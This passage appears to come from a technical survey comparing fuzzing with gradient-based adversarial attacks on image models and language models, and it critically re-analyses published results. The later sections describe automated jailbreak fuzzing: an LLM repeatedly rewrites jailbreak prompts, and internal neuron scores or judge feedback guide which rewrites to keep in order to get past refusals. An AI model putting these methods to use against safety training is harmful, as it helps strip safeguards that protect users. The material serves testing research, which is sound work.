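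DeepSearch changes neighboring pixels together to reduce the number of queries. Using 4 × 4 blocks, for example, would cut the 3,072 queries to 192. After finding a failure, it uses its remaining queries to shrink the change. Zhang and colleagues compared it with four other black-box attacks on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with the same limit on queries. They report that it was the most effective on both ordinary and hardened networks and made the smallest changes.

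DeepSearch's results show that fuzzing can compete with specialized attacks when gradients are unavailable. They don't support coverage guidance, because DeepSearch doesn't use neuron activations. A tester who has the model's weights gains little from DeepSearch, because a single backward pass replaces its first round.

### When gradients mislead

A gradient-based attack can fail without any sign that something is wrong. Suppose a developer multiplies all of a network's class scores by 100. The predicted labels stay the same, but a top class that led the runner-up by 2 now leads by 200. Softmax then gives the runner-up a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, which is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number and rounds to 0. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is now 0 for every pixel, so FGSM leaves the image unchanged and the model looks robust. The Carlini-Wagner attack still works because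 it uses the difference between class scores instead of probabilities.

Rounding has a similar effect. If a model first rounds each pixel to one of eight levels, a tiny change to the input usually doesn't change the output, and the gradient is 0 almost everywhere. An attacker can often get around this by ignoring the rounding in the backward pass.

AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, is the standard defense against such mistakes in robustness evaluation. It combines four attacks and counts an image as a failure if any of them succeeds:

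- Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the usual loss.
- Auto-PGD aimed at particular wrong classes, with a loss that divides the margin by the spread of the scores, so that multiplying all scores by 100 has no effect.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
- Square Attack, which changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help.

Square Attack uses no gradients at all. The standard test therefore already includes a kind of fuzzing, as a check on its gradient-based parts.

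Stronger attacks also take much longer to find each extra failure. Benchaira and Cherif timed several attacks, each with a perturbation budget of 8/255, on a CIFAR-10 network that had undergone adversarial training, in which a network learns to correctly classify adversarial examples generated against it throughout training.

| Attack | Images misclassified | Time relative to FGSM |
|---|---|---|
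| FGSM | 35.5% | 1 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 39.2% | 5.7 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 40.2% | 53 |
| Auto-PGD | 40.2% | 130 |

These percentages include images that the network misclassifies even without an attack. FGSM needs by far the least computation per failure, but it misses about one in nine of the failures that the longer attacks find.

### Few settings and discrete inputs

Gradients help most when many values can change independently, and natural mutations have very few. A rotation has only its angle. Trying every whole degree from −15 to 15 takes 31 forward passes, and a gradient is unlikely to improve on that by much. Ten values each of brightness, contrast and angle make 1,000 combinations, which random mutation can cover well.

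PGD produces faint noise with a very specific pattern, which a camera is unlikely to produce by accident. A failure caused by this noise matters a great deal if an attacker can alter the input, but much less if the concern is bad weather.

Gradient-based attacks also have trouble with discrete inputs. An Android malware detector may use features that are either 0 or 1, such as whether an app requests access to the camera. FGSM with a budget of 0.1 could change such a feature from 0 to 0.1, a value no real app can have. An attack can still use the gradient to estimate the effect of switching each feature on, and testing only the few with the largest estimates saves many model runs. However, the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and going from 0 to 1 is a large one, so the attack has to run the model to check each candidate. A fuzzer can flip the features directly, without an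 estimate.

### Making the comparison fair

A fair comparison requires both methods to have the same allowed inputs. If the fuzzer may rotate an image while PGD may change each pixel by only 8/255, a difference in failures may come entirely from these different limits. The tester can either restrict the fuzzer to pixel noise within the attack's limit or let the attack choose the rotation angle and brightness too.

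A fair comparison also gives both methods the same amount of computation, counted in forward and backward passes. Ten-step PGD takes ten of each, plus a forward pass to check the result. A backward pass usually takes one to two times as long as a forward pass, so one run is equivalent to 21 to 31 forward passes. If a fuzzer gets 10,000 mutations per seed, as BayesWarp did, the same computation allows roughly 320 to 480 runs of ten-step PGD. The attack should use those runs to try new random starts and to target each wrong class in turn.

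Comparisons between fuzzing and gradient-based attacks should measure the share of seeds with at least one failure, because an attack usually stops after one failure per seed while a fuzzer keeps producing variants.

### DeepHunter against PGD

The best-known direct comparison falls short of these standards. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) generated 1,000 images with DeepHunter and 1,000 with PGD for each of eight networks. The table shows four of these networks, including the only one on which DeepHunter did better than PGD. Distance is the largest change to any pixel in an image, averaged over images.

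| Network (dataset) | Failures, DeepHunter | Failures, PGD | Distance, DeepHunter | Distance, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | 84.3% | 100% | 0.963 | 0.3 |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-10) | 94.4% | 88.7% | 3.114 | 0.031 |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | 94.4% | 99.8% | 3.242 | 0.031 |
| SADL-1 (SVHN) | 61.7% | 100% | 0.689 | 0.031 |

PGD therefore usually caused more failures with much smaller changes, but the distances don't reliably measure how much smaller. A pixel value between 0 and 1 can't change by 3.1, so the CIFAR-10 figures for the two tools probably use different scales. DeepHunter's rotations and shifts also inflate the figures, and Yan and colleagues accept that this distance isn't an ideal measure.

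The limits don't match either. Yan and colleagues state that both tools had a limit of 0.2 × 255, or 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale, but PGD's average on MNIST is 0.3, and PGD stayed at 0.031 on the other two datasets. DeepHunter had more freedom on every dataset, so the unequal limits can't explain PGD's higher failure rates, though they could explain DeepHunter's lead on VGG-16.

In a second experiment, Yan and colleagues limited how much coverage could change during the gradient-based attack. The attack still succeeded on almost 100% of images. Failures are therefore easy to find without changing coverage much, which fits Harel-Canada and colleagues' finding that rewarding coverage made attacks weaker.

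*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated the study and extended it to a larger model, higher-resolution images and more ways of generating tests. It reached the same main conclusion, that coverage-driven methods were less effective than gradient-based ones.

### Repairing failures by retraining

Developers often look for failures so they can retrain the model on them. Yan and colleagues retrained one copy of each network on images from coverage-guided testing and gave another copy adversarial training with PGD. They tested both copies on images from each method. The table shows accuracy after retraining, with the change from the original network in percentage points.

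| Network | Retrained with | Ordinary images | Coverage-guided images | PGD images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 (MNIST) | Coverage-guided images | 98.7% (+0.1) | 90.3% (+2.4) | 0% (0) |
| LeNet-1 (MNIST) | PGD | 97.6% (−1.1) | 91.3% (+3.4) | 19.2% (+19.2) |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | Coverage-guided images | 75.4% (−16.4) | 60.5% (+1.4) | 0.1% (+0.1) |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | PGD | 86.7% (−5.0) | 57.5% (−1.7) | 36.6% (+36.6) |
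| SADL-1 (SVHN) | Coverage-guided images | 94.0% (+4.3) | 83.0% (+6.9) | 0% (0) |
| SADL-1 (SVHN) | PGD | 85.8% (−3.9) | 71.3% (−4.8) | 46.6% (+46.6) |

Retraining on coverage-guided images gave almost no protection against PGD. Adversarial training with PGD helped against PGD, but it made all three SVHN networks and both CIFAR-10 networks slightly worse on the coverage-guided images. On MNIST, it improved results on those images a little, by 0.2 to 3.4 points.

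The coverage-guided columns don't measure repair very well. The original LeNet-1 already classified about 88% of those images correctly, so there was little to repair. Retraining VGG-16 on coverage-guided images lowered its accuracy to about 10% on every kind of image, which is chance level for ten classes. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the very large changes in DeepHunter's images.

Adversarial training with gradient-based methods doesn't protect models against the failures that coverage-driven tools find. One proposed explanation is that the two methods alter images differently. In particular, the reason may be that coverage-driven tools can use mutations with no useful derivative, which a gradient-based method can't reproduce. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* tested this by restricting the coverage-driven tools to differentiable mutations.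 Adversarial training with gradient-based methods still didn't repair the failures they found.

A likelier explanation is that the training covered a different region of inputs from the one the fuzzer tests. Suppose PGD training used a budget of 0.031 and the fuzzer brightens the whole image by 0.1. Brightening is differentiable, but it moves every pixel more than three times as far as the training allowed. The model was trained on patterned noise in a small box around each image, not on brightness changes, and robustness to one doesn't guarantee robustness to the other.

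Retraining can also create new weaknesses. Dong and colleagues suggest that the retrained model may differ so much from the original that it is effectively a new model. If so, accuracy on the old failures is poor evidence of repair. A tester should run the fuzzer and the attack again on the retrained model, starting from seeds not used in retraining.

### Fuzzers that follow gradients

Many tools that researchers call fuzzers are partly gradient-based attacks. *White-Box Test Input Generation for Enhancing Deep Neural Network Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of metric-guided fuzzers that change the seed along the gradient of a weighted sum of one or more test metrics. DLFuzz and ADAPT use metrics based on neuron coverage. RobOT uses the loss and a measure of how close an input comes to the highest loss in its neighborhood, which makes it very similar to PGD.

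Guo and colleagues point out that gradient-based attacks tend to produce very similar inputs when the gradient is small, and that gradients contain no information about whether a failure is of a new kind. Their tool, SUNTest, replaces gradient steps with ordinary mutations such as noise, blur and rotation. It keeps a mutated image if the image activates suspicious neurons more strongly or lies far from the failures found so far. It also favors mutations that have recently produced new kinds of failure, meaning new pairs of true and predicted class.

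Each tool started from 200 seeds and ran for five iterations, so it could produce about 1,000 inputs. The table gives averages over six ways of choosing the seeds, for two of the eight networks.

| Tool | Failures, LeNet-5 (MNIST) | Kinds of failure | Failures, VGG-19 (CIFAR-100) | Kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz | 551 | 54 | 786 | 342 |
| ADAPT | 197 | 30 | 670 | 267 |
| RobOT | 308 | 29 | 898 | 188 |
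| SUNTest | 633 | 73 | 932 | 464 |

On VGG-19, RobOT found 14% more failures than DLFuzz but only 55% as many kinds of failure. This is expected of a tool that mainly raises the loss, since such a tool tends to push each image toward its easiest wrong class.

SUNTest's lead is harder to interpret because it can rotate images and set pixels to arbitrary values, while the other three tools make smaller changes to pixels. On LeNet-5, its images scored about 290 times as high on NeuraL Coverage as DLFuzz's. Guo and colleagues read high coverage as a sign of diversity, but it could equally come from much larger changes to the images. None of the tools was a plain attack such as PGD, so we can't tell from the experiment whether guiding the search with any of the metrics works better than following the gradient of the loss.

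The choice of seeds made as much difference as the choice of tool. With randomly chosen seeds on LeNet-5, DLFuzz caused 455 failures and SUNTest 595. When the seeds were the images on which the model was least certain, DLFuzz caused 984 and SUNTest 683. Uncertain images have small margins, which a single gradient step can often cross. With these seeds, SUNTest ranked last of the four tools on failures across all eight networks, but it still found the most kinds of failure on five of the networks.

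Some fuzzers and random-search attacks also use gradients. Zhang and Sui's batch fuzzer uses a gradient step for half its batches. Benchaira and Cherif's attack runs simulated annealing, a random search that accepts some changes for the worse, less and less often as it goes on, to avoid getting stuck near a poor solution. It then takes one FGSM step. They report that it fooled hardened networks on 83.6% of images, compared with an average of 51.9% for FGSM, PGD and similar attacks.

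That result should be reproduced before anyone relies on it. According to the published formula, the search looks for changes that lower the loss, which would make the image easier to classify. The single gradient step at the end would then start from a worse point than PGD and still have to outperform 100 PGD steps. Either the formula doesn't match the code, or something else produced the high success rate.

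A fuzzer that keeps a corpus and an attack that handles each seed separately can use the same gradient step. It is therefore more useful to compare tools by how they choose changes, which inputs they keep, and which changes they allow than by whether they are called fuzzers or attacks.

### How to choose

The choice depends mostly on the allowed changes and on access to the model:

1. If the allowed changes have only a few settings, such as angle, brightness and fog strength, use a fuzzer or simply try a grid of values. Gradients add little here.
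2. If the model takes continuous inputs, every input value may change a little, and a backward pass is available, start with a gradient-based attack. PGD with several random starts is enough during development. A published robustness figure should come from AutoAttack.
3. If only the class scores are visible, use a search guided by the margin, such as DeepSearch or Square Attack, and measure its cost in queries.
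4. If the inputs are discrete, fuzz with mutations that always produce valid inputs. Where gradients are available, use them to decide which mutations to try first.
5. If a gradient-based attack finds few failures, give a margin-guided search the same seeds, limits and number of passes. Any seed that the search breaks and the attack doesn't is a reason to suspect the gradients.

A tester who also needs varied failures for retraining should run both methods with separate budgets. A gradient-based attack aimed at each wrong class in turn covers small input changes, and a fuzzer with natural mutations covers large ones.

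## Applying coverage-guided fuzzing to language models

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers and pass these lists through a stack of similar blocks. In each block, an attention layer combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward layer then processes each token separately. A fuzzer for such a model runs the usual loop, but it needs different mutations, a different oracle and a different definition of a neuron.

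### Mutating text without changing the right answer

Tokens are discrete, so a limit on how much each pixel may change has no direct equivalent in text. A gradient step on a token's embedding also usually produces a vector that matches no token. Text fuzzers instead limit the kind and number of edits, for example to a misspelling, a synonym or a repeated word.

A small edit to the input can change the correct answer. Ren and colleagues rule out swapping the positions of words, because "I saw a man with a telescope" would become "I saw a telescope with a man". Their fuzzer replaces words with synonyms, changes tenses and repeats words. But changing the tense can change the correct answer in one of their tasks, which is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. "A man is eating" implies "He is having a meal" but not "He had a meal". If a model correctly changes its answer after this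 edit, an oracle that looks for changed answers wrongly reports a failure.

Misspellings are safer mutations. In one example, misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" changes a model's prediction of whether two questions mean the same thing. A reader still recognizes the word, so the model has made a real mistake.

Ren and colleagues count an edited text as adversarial if the edit changes the model's prediction. They describe such texts in one place as similar in meaning to the original and in another as altered in meaning. A changed prediction is an error only if the meaning stays similar, so the tester should have people label a random sample of the reported failures, as with images.

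### Judging open-ended answers

A sentiment classifier has a fixed list of labels, so a changed label can still serve as the oracle. A translator or chatbot can give many good answers to the same input, so a different answer isn't necessarily worse.

For translation and summarization, Ren and colleagues use BLEU, which scores how many short word sequences an output shares with a reference text written in advance. In safety testing, the oracle is usually a judge that decides whether the response breaks the rules. In *NeuronFuzz*, Xu, Roslan and colleagues (2026) used two safety classifiers and asked people to decide whenever the two disagreed. This misses any mistake that both classifiers make, just as differential testing does.

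Many chatbots also pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and pass the next time. A tester can turn off the randomness, or run each failing prompt several times and report how often it fails.

### Choosing the neurons

To measure coverage in a transformer, a tester has to decide which numbers count as neurons. Ren and colleagues use the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers, including the feed-forward layer's intermediate values. They leave out the query, key and value vectors, which the attention layer uses to combine information across tokens.

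Each of these neurons has a separate value for every token, and Ren and colleagues average these values across the text. This gives the same number of activations for texts of any length, but as with image channels, the average can hide a local change such as a single misspelling.

Xu and colleagues take the maximum over the tokens instead. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, read only the last token of the prompt. In the models they tested, tokens have access only to earlier ones, so only the last token has access to the whole prompt.

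Some coverage criteria do not scale to large models. Zhou and colleagues needed 5.2 terabytes to store the activations for 8,000 prompts, so it was impractical to learn each neuron's range from the full training data, as k-multisection and boundary coverage require. Ren and colleagues used both criteria, but on small models they had fine-tuned for particular tasks, each with its own training set.

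### Harmless noise against adversarial text

Ren and colleagues tested seven coverage criteria on six transformers. BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT read a whole text at once, GPT-2 and LLaMA generate text token by token, and T5 combines the two designs. The models have between 12 million and 7 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. The six tasks were translation, summarization and four kinds of classification (news topics, film reviews, pairs of questions, and whether one sentence follows from another).

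For the main experiment, the researchers took 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly, with equal numbers from each class. They then added either 5,000 copies edited with harmless noise, which the model still classified correctly, or 5,000 copies edited by standard attacks on text classifiers, which it got wrong. Because both additions are the same size, coverage should rise more with the adversarial texts if the criterion responds to errors. The table gives the rise in coverage in percentage points, with noise first and adversarial text second.

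| Criterion | Decoder-only (GPT-2, LLaMA) | Encoder-only (BERT family) | Encoder-decoder (T5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 / 4.1 | 2.4 / 2.6 | 2.8 / 3.0 |
| k-multisection, 100 sections | 3.8 / 4.2 | 2.8 / 2.9 | 4.2 / 4.4 |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6 / 22.1 | 19.3 / 19.8 | 20.8 / 19.9 |
| Causality-aware coverage | 0.1 / 0.6 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 0.6 |

According to the abstract, adversarial text added 0.32 points more coverage than noise, averaged over all criteria and settings. The results section also gives 0.28, and the increases in the published table work out to 0.23. All three figures are small next to the 4.6 points that noise adds by itself, so nearly all the extra coverage comes from adding new text, whether or not the model gets it wrong.

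Ren and colleagues repeated the comparison on five subsamples and found that adversarial text had a statistically significant advantage in causality-aware coverage for all three kinds of model. But an attack keeps editing a text until the prediction changes, so the adversarial texts may contain more edits than the noisy ones. Matching the two sets on the number of edited words would show whether this explains the advantage.

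### Diversity and balance

Coverage did better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 real texts with two suites made by lightly editing a small subset of them, one of the same size and one larger. They expected the real texts to score highest and the smaller edited suite lowest. They report this order in 26 of 33 classification cases in the abstract, and in 44 of 56 cases in the results section, counting the generation tasks. In the published tables, the order holds in 43 of 55 cases. Most exceptions come from NeuraL Coverage and its order-dependent variant, or from neuron coverage with a threshold so low that every suite scores close to 100%.

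They also varied the balance between classes, using 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split equally between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 cases. BERT's neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 rose from 59.0% to 67.5% to 83.0%.

These results support using coverage to check whether a large unlabeled collection of text is repetitive. When the labels are known, counting them is a simpler way to check balance. The results are less encouraging for fuzzing, because a mutation can raise coverage by moving a text toward a class the corpus lacks, without causing the model to make a mistake.

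### Does coverage help a text fuzzer?

The fourth experiment used coverage to guide fuzzing. Each run started from 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 mutated ones. The guided fuzzer saved any text that changed the model's answer and put any text that raised coverage back in the queue. When the fuzzer combined three coverage criteria, it requeued a text that raised any of them.

| Guidance | Adversarial texts in 10,000 | Time | Fall in BLEU on generation tasks |
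|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | not reported | 7.11% |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 s | 7.56% |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 s | 7.94% |
| Strong-activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 s | 7.61% |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 s | 10.65% |

The abstract gives the gain from combining all three as 4.56%, which is the percentage-point difference between 15.89% and 20.45%. The relative gain is 29%. The introduction gives 3.35% for the same gain, with no explanation for the discrepancy.

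Neuron coverage by itself made no detectable difference, since two runs of this size could easily differ by 50 texts by chance. The combined result is too large to attribute to chance, but it doesn't show that the coverage signal was responsible.

The unguided baseline apparently mutated only the original texts, while the guided fuzzer also mutated texts it had already changed. If one round of edits changed the model's answer 15.9% of the time and two rounds changed it 25% of the time, a fuzzer that split its tests evenly between the two would reach 20.4%, almost exactly the combined result, even if it chose texts at random. A fair baseline would return as many texts to its queue as the guided fuzzer does, but choose them randomly, as in the controlled comparison for image models.

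The pattern across criteria fits this explanation. Neuron coverage with a low threshold saturates, so few texts would enter the queue and the result would stay close to the baseline. Boundary coverage lets in more texts. Ren and colleagues attribute the combined gain to criteria that complement each other, but strong-activation coverage can't add anything to boundary coverage, because any input that raises it also raises boundary coverage. The combination should therefore accept the same texts as neuron and boundary coverage together. Yet it gained 230 more texts than boundary coverage alone, while neuron coverage gained only 15 by itself. More chaining or variation between runs could explain some of this gap.

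If the reported times cover whole runs, neuron coverage found about 16 adversarial texts per second and the combination about 8. An unguided fuzzer skips the coverage calculation, so it should find at least about 16 per second, roughly twice the combination's rate. The reported times may instead include only the time added by guidance. In that case, the combination would find more texts than an unguided fuzzer in the same time only if the unguided run took more than about 15 minutes, assuming the unguided fuzzer's success rate held up over a longer run.

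On the generation tasks, a larger fall in BLEU may partly measure damage to the input. If a mutation changes "The minister will resign" to "The minister resigned", a correct translation no longer matches the reference, so the score falls. Several rounds of edits would make this worse. Ren and colleagues attribute the larger fall to "more semantically disruptive perturbations". To separate this effect from model errors, a tester could compare outputs from texts with equal numbers of edits and have bilingual readers judge a sample against the mutated source.

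### Harmful and ordinary prompts

Much chatbot testing concerns jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model produce content its developers trained it to refuse. Zhou and colleagues measured coverage on four models with 125 million to 27 billion parameters, starting from 1,500 ordinary questions and adding 500 prompts of one kind at a time. In the attention layers, neuron coverage rose by an average of 3.2% with paraphrases of the ordinary questions, 6.2% with plain harmful requests and 15.2% with jailbreaks. Coverage distinguished these groups less well when measured in the feed-forward layers or, in the larger models, on the response tokens.

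Zhou and colleagues conclude that coverage can recognize attacks, but coverage may rise because of the long, unusual templates that jailbreaks often wrap around a request. The jailbreaks raised coverage most even in the two models without safety training, which have no refusals to get around. Harmless questions in the same templates would be a good control.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, ran nearly the reverse experiment. They started from harmful requests and added other prompts. They used two collections of test prompts, SorryBench and ORBench, and three models with 7 billion parameters each. The table shows the average change in coverage for five neuron-level criteria and six criteria of their own.

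| Prompts added | Neuron criteria, SorryBench | Neuron criteria, ORBench | New criteria, SorryBench | New criteria, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | +8.8% | +7.9% | +5.8% | +11.0% |
| Paraphrases | +7.8% | +21.7% | +1.7% | +6.7% |
| Ordinary requests | +21.6% | +43.3% | +0.8% | +2.7% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +9.6% | +12.9% | +7.7% | +17.9% |

Ordinary requests raised neuron coverage two to three times as much as successful jailbreaks did. Together, the two studies suggest that prompts unlike those already in the suite raise neuron coverage. A fuzzer that starts from harmful requests and is guided by neuron coverage could therefore drift toward harmless text.

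Zhou and colleagues also ran a small fuzzing trial with a fairer baseline than Ren and colleagues used. They started from five jailbreak prompts for Llama-2-7B-Chat and had GPT-4 rewrite each one ten times per round. The guided version continued from the rewrite that raised coverage most, and the random version continued from one of the ten picked at random, so both built up changes over five rounds. The guided version succeeded in 32 of 250 attempts, and the random version succeeded in 12.

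This is the best evidence here that coverage can guide a search, but it comes from just five starting prompts. The guided version led 6 to 2 after the first round, before either version had selected anything, so that part of the lead was luck. The remaining lead of 26 to 10 is clear, though a single successful line of rewrites could account for much of it. Repeating the trial with 50 or 100 starting prompts would be more informative than adding rounds.

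### Coverage over learned features

The new criteria from Wei and colleagues replace neurons with directions in the model's activations. They run 100 harmful prompts through the model and use principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions along which data varies most, to extract 64 directions from the middle layers. The strength of direction j in a prompt x is

fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ₀),

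where h(x) is the list of activations, μ₀ is its average over the 100 prompts and vⱼ is the direction. With two activations, a difference from the average of (4, 4) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8) give a strength of 5.6. In the simplest criterion, a direction is covered once some prompt exceeds 5.

Ordinary requests score low partly because the directions come only from harmful prompts. When the test prompts came from categories of harm missing from the 100, scores on the three criteria based on combinations of directions fell by an average of 34%. A fuzzer guided by such a measure would tend to explore kinds of harm the tester already knows about.

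The criteria look more useful for sorting existing prompts. Wei and colleagues mixed useful SorryBench prompts with an equal number of paraphrases and ordinary requests, ranked them in batches and kept the top half. With the new criteria, useful prompts scored 70% on their measure, against 25% with neuron criteria. Random ranking should score about 50%, so the neuron criteria did worse than chance.

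Sparse autoencoders offer a finer set of features. They are separate networks trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a few active features out of many thousands. People can often recognize what a feature responds to, such as legal language or a certain kind of coding error, so a tester could see which topics a test suite has missed. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) uses such features to look for gaps in benchmarks and models, and *Less is Enough* (2026) uses feature coverage to generate more varied data.

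Feature coverage can also saturate. In *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025), roughly 10,000 prompts activated over 99% of the features of several autoencoders trained on a model's first layer. Coverage was lower in deeper layers, probably because some features there are rare or never activate, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the tests missed something.

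The score also depends on which autoencoder the tester uses. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reviews evidence that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features. Later work suggests the unstable features carry little information, so a tester could train two or three autoencoders and count only the features that recur.

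### Fuzzing prompts with output feedback alone

Many prompt fuzzers use no signal from inside the model under test. A language model rephrases, shortens or expands a set of prompt templates, the fuzzer sends the results to the model under test, and a judge scores the responses. Templates whose responses score well go back into the corpus. This works on any model that a tester can query. *Content Fuzzing for Escaping Information Cocoons on Digital Social Media* (2026), which applies fuzzing to social media posts, points out that the feedback only has to correlate with progress toward the goal. It can come from a trained classifier or from the probability the model gives to a particular response.

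If the judge only returns pass or fail, most attempts on a well-defended model get the same score, which gives the fuzzer no way to identify the refused prompts that came closest to succeeding. Each attempt also requires generating a full response. Xu and colleagues address both problems with a score calculated from a small set of neurons whose activity separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The score is available before the model generates any text, and on the three models with enough successes to check, its ranking of prompts closely matched how often they succeeded.

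This signal works like the margin of an image classifier. It measures how close the model is to one known kind of failure and doesn't reward novelty, so its success isn't evidence for coverage guidance. Xu and colleagues' fuzzer succeeded on at least as many test questions as every output-based method on all five models whose internals it used. But the methods also mutate prompts differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the signal's effect.

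The fastest output-based method still took less time per success than the internal signal on three of the five models. Those times cover only the questions a method solved, which favors methods that solve only the easy ones. Dividing the total running time, including failed searches, by the number of questions solved would give a fairer figure.
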